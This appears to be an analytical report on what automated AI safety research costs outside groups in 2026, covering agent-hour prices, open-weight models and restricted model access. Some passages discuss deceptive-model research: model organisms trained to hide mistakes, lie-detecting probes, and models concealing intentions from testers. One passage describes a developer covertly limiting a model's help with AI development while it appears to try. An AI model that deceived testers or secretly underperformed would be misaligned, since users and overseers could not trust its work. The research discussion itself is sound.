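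OpenAI's free plans for academics are of limited use for automated safety research because they cover ChatGPT but not the API. A professor can speed up research by asking ChatGPT to check a proof or explain a paper. But an auditor agent needs software to send thousands of messages and read the replies, which is too much for a graduate student to do by hand.

### Limits on how much a group can buy

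Discounts also allow more agent-hours under the monthly spending caps. At the discounted $4 per agent-hour, the caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on Anthropic's standard tiers allow 125, 250 and 50,000 agent-hours. The largest cap is enough to run about 68 agents all month, compared with twelve without caching. A small nonprofit will usually run out of grant money before it reaches that cap, but a well-funded one could reach it with a single large audit and would then have to negotiate a higher limit.

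Limits on tokens per minute work differently, and their effect depends heavily on whether cached text counts towards them. The agent above reads about 88,000 tokens a minute if cached text counts, and about 3,300 if only new text does. A limit that stops a group at twenty agents under the first rule would allow more than 500 under the second.

Rate limits come from the same chip shortage that raises the developer's opportunity cost. When customers want more than the chips can produce, a company can raise its price until some leave, or keep the price and ration. Anthropic does some rationing. A developer can lift the limits for evaluators by special arrangement, but this depends on its goodwill.

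### One agent-hour by each route

Every row in the table below is for the same agent-hour on Opus 5.5, rounded to $22 without caching and $4 with it. The developer's rows use Anthropic's average markup for the first half of 2026, so they would change if research tokens cost more or less to serve than average. The batch row assumes the two discounts combine.

| Who pays, and how | Cost of the agent-hour | Conditions |
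|---|---|---|
| Outside group, API without caching | $22 | Badly configured software, or long waits between steps |
| Outside group, API with caching | $4 | Within the rate limits |
| Outside group, caching and batch | $2 | Only for work that can wait |
| Outside group, $200 plan used for $1,000 of API-priced work | $0.80 | Suits one person's agents |
| Outside group, $200 plan at the reported maximum | $0.06 | Uncertain figure; the developer can lower the limits |
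| Outside group, research credits | Nothing | Until the credits run out |
| Academic on a free ChatGPT plan | Not available | The plan doesn't include the API |
| Developer, average serving cost | $0.58 | Chips to spare |
| Developer, chips rented at short notice | $1.17 | If they cost twice as much as usual |
| Developer, hour displaces a sale | $3.34 | Customers waiting and no more chips to rent |
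| Developer's safety team, as it sees the cost | Nothing | Until it has used its allotment |

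## Whether the research work itself is getting cheaper

An hour of agent work on Opus 5.5 costs an outside group about $4 today. Whether the work gets cheaper over the next year depends on which model the group uses. If past trends continue, a study that uses $1,000 of inference today would cost about $930 to repeat a year later with the same model. It might cost only $20 with the cheapest model that then matches this year's test scores, but it could cost $3,000 or even $18,000 with a model that matches the new year's best scores.

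The estimates come from three sets of price data. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025) did much the same but also counted the tokens each model used. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market, as statistical offices do for computers.

| What stays the same | Whose estimate | $1,000 of inference a year later |
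|---|---|---|
| A test score, priced per token | Epoch AI (median) | $20 |
| A test score, counting the tokens used | Gundlach and colleagues | $100 to $200 |
| Average ability of the models on sale, priced per token | Zhu | $600 |
| The model itself, priced per token | Zhu | $930 |
| Being the best available | Gundlach and colleagues | $3,000 to $18,000 |

### The cheapest model that passes

Epoch AI matched prices to scores on six benchmarks (standard tests). For a given score, such as GPT-4's, its researchers went through models in order of release and kept each one that did at least as well at a lower price than any before it. They then fitted an exponential trend to those prices, which combine three parts input with one part output. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they kept these models:

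| Date | Cheapest model at least as good as GPT-4 | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted price trend falls 40-fold a year, but actual prices fell unevenly. They dropped 46-fold between February and May 2024 and hardly moved in the next seven months.

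Across all six benchmarks and many score levels, inference prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest trends began after January 2024, and the median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI used only data from after that date. Epoch AI was unsure whether prices would keep falling this fast. Some of the spread probably comes from small samples, since a trend could be based on as few as four models.

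The median is a poor forecast for research agents. The data stop in February 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI left these models out because they use so many tokens that their price per token understates what they cost to run. Most agents that do automated research today run on reasoning models. Test scores also measure only part of what a researcher needs. Phi 4 beat GPT-4 on the science questions by 53% to 33%, but that is weak evidence that it could run experiments unattended overnight.

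### Counting the tokens

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the token problem by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Using prices collected from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated that the cost of a given score among the best-value models fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition maths problems.

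They also looked at SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults and is the closest of the three to a research agent's work. Their best estimate is a 4.7-fold fall in cost, but it rests on 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of task most relevant here.

Gundlach and colleagues credit better algorithms with roughly a threefold fall in price each year and better hardware with about 30%, and attribute the rest to competition. Better algorithms and hardware also lower the developer's own costs. Thinner margins would narrow the gap between developers and outsiders because they help only the developer's customers, but Anthropic's margins have been growing.

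Zhu built a price index for the whole market in text and code models, not only the cheapest ones. It combines 21,024 published prices with an ability score for each model, estimated from thousands of benchmark results. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), while the price of any one model fell only 7% a year. Average prices rose slightly, so the whole fall came from new models that did more for about the same money.

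That 40% fall is far smaller than a 50-fold fall, and Zhu's focus on the whole market explains only part of the difference. Even for the cheapest models above two fixed levels of ability, Zhu found that prices fell 37% and 57% a year. The period probably matters too, because the fastest falls Epoch AI found came in 2024, before the months Zhu's 40% figure covers.

Zhu's result also depends on the months and benchmarks included. Two months in 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, account for half of the fall, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the annual rate of decline to 35%. Removing six benchmarks that may have been in some models' training data lowers it to 29%. In all the main variants, Zhu's best estimate is that the price of ability fell several times faster than the price of individual models,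 but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

A research group pays for finished tasks, and public data on what those cost are poor. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and estimated the trend in three ways. The cost of a task rose 36% a year by one estimate, more than doubled each year by another, and fell 38% a year by the third. All three estimates are compatible with no change. Zhu withdrew an earlier version's result on task costs because the data could not establish even that these costs fell faster for a given level of ability than for a given model.

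The main problem is that another organisation, Artificial Analysis, counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI report in which Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models used in that estimate, so they cannot confirm or refute it.

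Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even though tokens generally got cheaper. These rates are rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders. They explain that if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the better score costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles.

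About half of the measured improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost. At the highest thinking setting, stored text grew from 27% to 38% of the cost, presumably because longer thinking leaves more to reread at every later step.

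Having agents think less can also raise the cost of each working fix. The paper's agents usually succeeded at any setting on four of the five tasks, so extra thinking on those barely helped. But on one of the four, agents that worked from the original bug report succeeded only 47% of the time at low effort, compared with 99% at high effort. Unless a low-effort run costs less than about half as much as a high-effort one, each working fix costs more at low effort. This comparison leaves out the cost of finding out which fixes failed.

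Using more agents also raises the cost. In Anthropic's August study, inference cost $4 an hour per agent, or $20 an hour per problem, because five agents worked on each.

### List prices since 2025

List prices are easier to track than the cost of tasks. The table below combines the May 2026 prices collected in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) with those on Anthropic's price page in November. Input and output prices are per million tokens. The last column applies each price to the hypothetical agent from the previous section, which rereads about 5 million tokens an hour. This assumes that every developer charges 10% of the input price for stored text.

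| Model | Price as of | Input | Output | Agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 model) | November 2026 | $15 | $75 | $15.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | $5 | $25 | $5.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | $5 | $30 | $5.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | $2 | $12 | $2.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | $4 | $20 | $4.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $8.06 |

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line by nearly three-quarters, then introduced a more expensive line above it. The investor Tunguz reported that Google's prices were roughly tripling each year from a low base, and that OpenAI had cut its flagship model's price and then raised it. Tunguz suggests that developers cut prices when cash is plentiful and they want customers, and raise them when cash is tight.

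Over a longer period, the price of the best model has fallen much less than the price of a fixed level of ability. With Epoch AI's mix of input and output tokens, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Fable 5.2 costs $16 now, a fall of just over half in more than three and a half years. Over the same period, the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell several-hundredfold.

In late 2025, many ordinary consumers could use the best AI models, but Gundlach and colleagues worried that if the cost of top performance kept rising, access might narrow to people and organisations with large budgets. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, gave a commercial reason to expect this: developers had been selling below cost to win customers and would have to show profits once they went public. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, predicted that they would raise prices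 "because they have to".

So far Anthropic's prices haven't followed that pattern. In the months before it filed to go public, the company cancelled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 and priced Opus 5.5 below Opus 4.7. Its prices were already far above its serving costs, so it didn't need to raise them to cover those costs. It might still raise them because customers would pay more, and it filed only weeks ago.

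The worry makes more sense as a claim about total spending. Axios also reported that companies were spending more on AI as token prices fell, according to Ramp, a firm that tracks business expenses. An outside group can easily afford an hour of Fable 5.2 at about $8, but it can't afford to run thousands of agents at once, as Anthropic's staff do. High prices may limit how many agents a small group runs long before they keep it from using the best model.

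### How many agents the chips could run

Chip supply gives some reason to expect agent-hours to get cheaper. In October 2026, Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* that the memory shipped in AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Anthropic's fleet of 30,000 agents is less than 0.1% of the lowest figure.

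If those 33 million agents ran all year at $4 an hour, customers would pay about $1.2 trillion, roughly 17 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Hardly anyone expects to sell that many agent-hours at today's price. Either the price will fall, or most of the chips will do something else, such as training new models. Both will probably happen, and developers may also use some of the extra capacity to run larger models that cost more per hour.

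Chips are also getting better at this kind of work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the connections between chips matter a lot for inference. The same raw computing capacity could therefore run about 77% more agents. If the price of raw computing stayed the same, the hardware cost of an agent-hour would fall by about 43% for the same model.

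### Newest model or last year's ability

An outside group can choose which of these trends applies to its work. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has $300,000 a year for inference and that one attempt at a project with the best model costs $100 in 2026. The example uses the lower ends of the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found, so each year the cost of the best results triples and the cost of any fixed level of ability falls to a fifth. The group can always use the newest model, always use the cheapest model that matches the previous year's best, or keep to the 2026 level of ability. The table shows how many attempts each choice buys.

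| Year | Always the newest | One year behind | 2026 ability throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3,000 | 45,000 | 3,000 |
| 2027 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 2028 | 333 | 5,000 | 75,000 |

A group that stays a year behind can always afford 15 times as many attempts (3 times 5) as one at the frontier, but both can afford fewer each year as they keep up with progress. Only the group that stops upgrading can afford more each year. That suits some safety work very well, such as repeating a published audit on more models or checking whether an old fix still holds.

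The newest model is the better buy only if each attempt is more than 15 times as likely to succeed as one at the older level of ability. That is impossible if the older level already succeeds more than about 7% of the time, since 15 times 7% is over 100%. If the older level succeeds once in a hundred attempts and the newest model once in five, the newest model is the better buy because it is 20 times as likely to succeed.

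If a person spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, that adds $50 per attempt. In 2027 an attempt then costs $350 with the newest model and $70 for a group that stays a year behind, so the cost advantage of staying behind shrinks from 15-fold to 5-fold. That group would spend 71% of its money on checking. Better models may need less checking, but they still need some. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

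Actual prices in late 2026 also favor the newest model more than the table does. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, not 15 times as much. Unless Fable uses many more tokens, a group loses much less by choosing it than the benchmark trends imply.

Groups that stay behind the frontier have to move to a new, cheaper model every year to get the savings, because Opus 4.1 still costs nearly four times as much per hour as Opus 5.5. Each move takes staff time to rewrite prompts and check that results from the two models are comparable.

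A group that studies the newest models has less choice about which models to run. In an audit, it can use a cheap model as the auditor, but the model being tested has to be the new one. If each side of the conversation costs $300 with the newest model, switching the auditor to the $20 option lowers the bill from $600 to $320.

The wait for a cheaper equivalent can be quite short. Gundlach and colleagues found that on AIME, a model costing $0.10 to run matched the performance of a $1.00 model about three months later. If the developer's staff had used the better model for three months before its release, an outside group that waits for the cheap version is six months behind them. If uplift doubles every six months, as in the earlier example, waiting raises the uplift gap from 1.4 to 2 but gives the group ten times as many attempts for the same money. That looks like a good trade for maths.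 On GPQA Diamond, however, the models below a fixed cost had almost stopped improving, so the wait for a cheap equivalent could have been long.

A developer whose computing budget is growing can use the newest model without making fewer attempts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. If its spending on research agents grows at the same rate and the cost of the best results triples each year, Anthropic can make a third more attempts with its newest model each year, while an outside group on a fixed grant can make a third as many as the year before.

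## Whether open-weight models can take the place of closed ones

A group that can't afford the newest closed models can use open-weight ones instead. In 2026 the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind the best closed models on sale, depending on the test, and the strongest open-weight model costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models can therefore do much of the work that outside groups now buy from Anthropic or OpenAI. They also have an advantage for research on models themselves, because anyone with the weights can look inside the model and retrain it.

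### How far behind they are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier estimate that ran to October 2025. This test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if its true score could plausibly be higher. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

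Other measurements cover narrower abilities or later dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists autumn results on cyber tasks and on a visual test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The most recent measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index designed to stay comparable over time.

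| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January to May (Epoch AI) | Best at each date | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Furniture photos, September (Epoch AI) | Best available | 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, October (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General index, December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
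| General index, December (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The GLM models come from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Kimi comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Ergo is the strongest open-weight model from an American company.

An open model's lag is smallest on the day it is released and grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later.

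The table probably understates the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. According to the post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open models run them badly. A research group that rents a hosted model runs the same risk and should check that the model performs as its developer claims.

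A model's index score can also change without any change to the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that in October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on its main index, three behind the leader, Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* now reports 47 for Kimi and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, but Kimi's eight-point drop came entirely from changes Artificial Analysis made to its tests.

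### Long tasks

Most benchmarks consist of short problems, while a research agent may work for days, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but on a task where 32 steps must all succeed, the first would finish 52% of the time and the second 19%.

AISI's longest published test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and on average it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The difference matters a lot to safety researchers because a missing hacking skill would hardly affect an agent that trains small models to be honest,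 but an agent that loses track of its plan would be bad at nearly everything. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks because it has few such simulations and did little to get the best out of the open models.

Moonshot's own figures look better. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers' tests of their own models deserve some suspicion, but if these scores are even roughly right, Kimi can do most of the practical work of running experiments.

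None of these tests involves doing safety research, so they are at best indirect evidence about automated safety research. A direct test would be fairly cheap, and it would be more useful to a research director than another three points on a general index. An outside group could rerun Anthropic's nine-agent experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro in place of Claude and see how close it gets to Claude's 97%. Kimi would cost roughly $2 per agent-hour, so 800 agent-hours of inference would come to about $1,600, plus the cost of training the small models.

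### Whether a constant lag means a constant gap

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag into a difference in what models can do. It uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On Mozilla's fit, open models are 4.4 months behind, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is therefore

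2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

When the best closed model in the fit could handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one could handle tasks of about 7 hours. If the lag and the doubling time don't change, the ratio stays at 1.74, but the difference in hours grows. Eleven months later, the best closed model would handle 48-hour tasks and the best open one 28-hour tasks.

How much the closed models' lead matters depends on the work. Each experiment in Anthropic's August study took half an hour of training, and a group that wants to run more experiments like these gains little from a model that can work alone for two days. Mozilla estimates that the choice between open and closed models matters for tasks of roughly eight to twelve hours, since both can do shorter tasks and neither can do longer ones. The cutoffs are not that sharp, because a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, but the principle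 seems right. For any fixed task, the closed model's advantage lasts a few months and then mostly disappears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

For a group that always wants to do the hardest tasks, the gap never closes, and it widens if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of three months, the same 4.4-month lag would give a ratio of 2.8. Nardo raised this problem about late access to closed models. It is worse for users of open models, who wait for the closed model's release and then for an open model to match it.

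A lag of only a few months can also mean a large gap in capability if the frontier has just jumped. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, when Claude Fable 5 already had 60. AISI likewise saw some of its largest jumps ever in cyber skills in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

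In Mozilla's fit, open models' task lengths have been doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. Open models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued, which seems unlikely. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but the gap on Epoch AI's general measure widened slightly.

### What they cost to rent

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison. That is half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. If Moonshot also charges 10% of the input price for stored text, the hypothetical agent from the earlier price comparisons costs $2.01 an hour on Kimi, compared with $4.03 on Opus 5.5 and $8.06 on Fable 5.2.

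Weaker open models can be far cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the average cost of one task on its index:

| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 |

The strongest open model cost nearly as much per task as OpenAI's, so the large savings come from using a weaker model. AISI's figures, which compare models of similar ability, are more encouraging. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference, though Mozilla reports that DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

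Competition explains some of this. Only Anthropic and the cloud companies it works with can sell Claude, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 11 companies that sell access to that model. A host that charged 6.8 times its costs would soon lose customers to the other ten. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro limits competition a little. Metro Libre reports that a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it hosts the model for others and has revenue above $20 million a year.

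### When renting machines is cheaper

A group can also rent the chips and run the model itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, but all 2.8 trillion have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would hold the model with almost no room left for the conversations. In practice the group would probably rent two servers of eight chips each.

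Assuming an H200 rents for $3 an hour, sixteen of them cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Dividing the $48 by the token bill for one agent-hour gives the number of agents that must run day and night before renting costs less than buying tokens.

| Alternative to renting | Price of an agent-hour | Agents running continuously | Agent-hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro by the token | $2.01 | 24 | 17,400 |
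| Claude Opus 5.5 by the token | $4.03 | 12 | 8,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 by the token | $8.06 | 6 | 4,300 |

The lower two rows assume that Kimi does the work as well as Claude, which is generous to Kimi. The break-even point against hosted Kimi is proportional to the rent, so it would be 16 agents at $2 a chip and 32 at $4. Someone also has to maintain the servers. If that takes 80 hours of an engineer's time a month, at $150 an hour, it adds $12,000 and raises the break-even point from 24 agents to 32.

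A nonprofit with $300,000 a year for inference has $25,000 a month, which is less than the rent on sixteen chips, so a group of that size is better off buying Kimi by the token. For one large experiment, though, it could rent the chips for a few days. Running 100 agents for 48 hours would cost about $9,600 in tokens or $2,300 in rented chips, if sixteen chips can keep up with 100 agents. They may not, because every agent's conversation also takes up memory.

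Smaller models avoid most of this expense. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on a good desktop graphics card, but the best of that size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, score only 20 on the index on which Kimi scores 47.

### What the weights allow

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A researcher with the weights can record and change these activations, which isn't possible through an API that returns only text. The researcher can record them while the model tells the truth and while it lies, then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe works, it might catch a lie that looks convincing in the written reply. The researcher can also change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which helps to show whether a pattern causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

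Access to a model's weights also lets researchers train it however they like. They can deliberately give it a flaw in order to study it, and such a model is called a model organism. For example, a nonprofit could train one copy of an open model to hide its refund mistakes, as the chatbot in the first section might, and another copy to report them honestly. It could then give both to auditor agents without saying which is which. Because the nonprofit knows which copy is flawed, it can score the auditors by how often they identify it. However, a flaw added on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

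Some questions require a helpful-only model, one that doesn't refuse requests, because a refusal doesn't show a tester what the model could have done. Developers can test such versions of their own models, but outsiders mostly can't. For open models, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) provides software that compares a safety-trained model with a helpful-only version of the same model, measuring what each version knows and how often it complies. Across Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference between the two versions grew with model size, so refusals hid more in the larger models. Because these models' weights are open, outsiders could establish this without any developer's permission.

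Another benefit of open weights, according to AISI, is that no provider can change or withdraw a model that a researcher has already downloaded. A university team can publish a result about Kimi K3.1 Pro and expect another team to be able to repeat it in five years, but it can't count on that with Opus 4.1. AISI also says that some safety research, including part of its own, needs the weights.

A model's weights don't show where a behaviour came from. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A researcher who finds that such a model flatters its users can locate the flattery in the activations, but can't look up which training examples caused it. Fully open models do exist, such as one that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code, but the best-known releases aren't among them.

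### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Most people want to know whether Claude or GPT is safe, and research on an open model answers that only if the models are alike in the relevant way. A method from Anthropic's nine-agent study worked on small Qwen models but had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4, so results on open models may not carry over to closed ones. However, that test compared models of very different sizes. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the August study's main experiments, so outside groups can now try a method on a very large model before asking a developer to try it on a closed one. Few of them could afford to train a model that size, because training takes far more memory than running it.

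Open-weight models may resemble closed ones more than their developers' separate origins suggest. Many people believe that Chinese developers trained their models partly on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, though several of those developers deny it. If they did, their models may have picked up some of the same habits, and we could learn a little more about flattery in Claude by studying it in Kimi. But distillation can copy what a model writes without copying the internal computation that produces it, so a probe that reads one model's activations may be useless on the other.

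An outside group can partly check whether a finding applies to closed models by testing it on several open models from different companies. A result that holds for Llama, Qwen and Kimi is much more likely to hold for a closed model than one tested only on Qwen. The group can also buy access to Claude and test findings about behaviour directly, but only Anthropic can test findings about activations on Claude.

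The worst flaws might also appear only in the strongest models. Suppose models start to hide their intentions from testers at a certain level of ability. Outsiders could study this in an open model four to seven months after the first closed model at that level went on sale, and the delay would be longer counted from when the developer's own staff began using it. Their work would help with the next generation of models but would come too late to warn anyone about the current one.

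### Who decides on the next release

Replacing closed models with open-weight ones depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models, which they can stop doing. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are a standard choice for safety experiments, made its larger Qwen 4 available only through an API. Google has not released a new series of its open Gemma models since April. Tom's Hardware also cites reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because tighter American export rules have cut its access to advanced chips, and that better defences against distillation are causing trouble for DeepSeek. The site estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

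A developer can also publish a model with some abilities missing. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The published version solves 81% of the problems on a hard security benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Leaving out the data was probably a responsible choice, but it makes Kimi a worse assistant for anyone who studies how AI agents attack computer systems.

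But there are signs that open models will remain available. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot kept its October promise to publish the model. American companies are also releasing stronger open models, most recently Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights and decided against it. Outsiders now depend on several companies in two countries, which is safer than depending on one.

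If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, outside groups would keep the ones they had downloaded, and most research on activations and model organisms could continue for years. But open models would become less attractive as research workers, because they would fall another month behind closed models every month. On Mozilla's figures, after a year closed models would handle tasks eight times as long as open models could, up from 1.74 times.

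## What outside safety groups could and could not run in 2026

For about two months in the spring of 2026, outside groups could not buy access to the strongest model at any price. Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos, the first model in a class above Opus, but gave it only to a few organisations it selected. Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding security holes in software. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), the limited rollout let Anthropic watch how people used the model, and let the chosen organisations find and patch holes before attackers could exploit them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, estimated in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the public waited more than two months after training finished.

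Anthropic picked these partners to defend software, which left out most people who study AI safety. In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo listed outside groups and wrote that, as far as Nardo knew in late June, almost none of them had access to the most powerful models.

The US government apparently also influenced who could use unreleased models. One commenter under Nardo's post said that developers used to arrange this access themselves but that the government now seemed to mediate it. The commenter later added that access may require official approval, and called this "extremely new". In 2023, an independent researcher could get a key to the base model of GPT-4 (the version before OpenAI trained it to hold conversations) by sending a Slack message. Nardo suspected that officials were worried about security and foreign competition and also favoured the developers. These are informal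 impressions from people who deal with the companies, so they are weak evidence of how officials decide.

Anthropic put a version of Mythos on general sale on June 9 as Claude Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the Opus models at the time. At those prices, the hypothetical agent from the earlier comparisons costs about $10 an hour, so a $500,000 grant would buy about 50,000 agent-hours. But one commenter recalled that the model was available for only "a day or so", and in late June Nardo was still waiting for a model of that class to go on general sale. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, was on Anthropic's public price list.

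### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also came with filters. When a safety classifier linked a request to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described a fourth limit only in the system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model. Anthropic would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development" without telling the user. Its examples of such requests were building the systems that prepare data and train a large model from scratch, linking many chips together for training, and designing AI chips.

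According to the system card, Anthropic could make Fable less useful for this purpose by changing the user's prompt before the model read it, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it worked, or adding a small set of parameters trained to have that effect. Fable would still answer politely and appear to be trying.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the technical limit. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models posed similar risks and who might have weaker safeguards. It also argued that the limit would stop the customers most willing to break its terms of service, which already barred using Claude to build competing models. The first reason is serious, because if a model really does speed up AI development, selling it without limits helps every rival, including the careless ones.

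Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. They could still affect a large share of outside safety work, because most traffic has nothing to do with AI research. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that outside safety work makes up 0.05% of Claude's traffic and a third of the affected requests. Then the limits would affect one in five safety requests. Similarly, if Anthropic had 300,000 organisations as customers, also an invented figure, 0.1% would be 300 of them, several times as many as the few dozen groups on Nardo's list.

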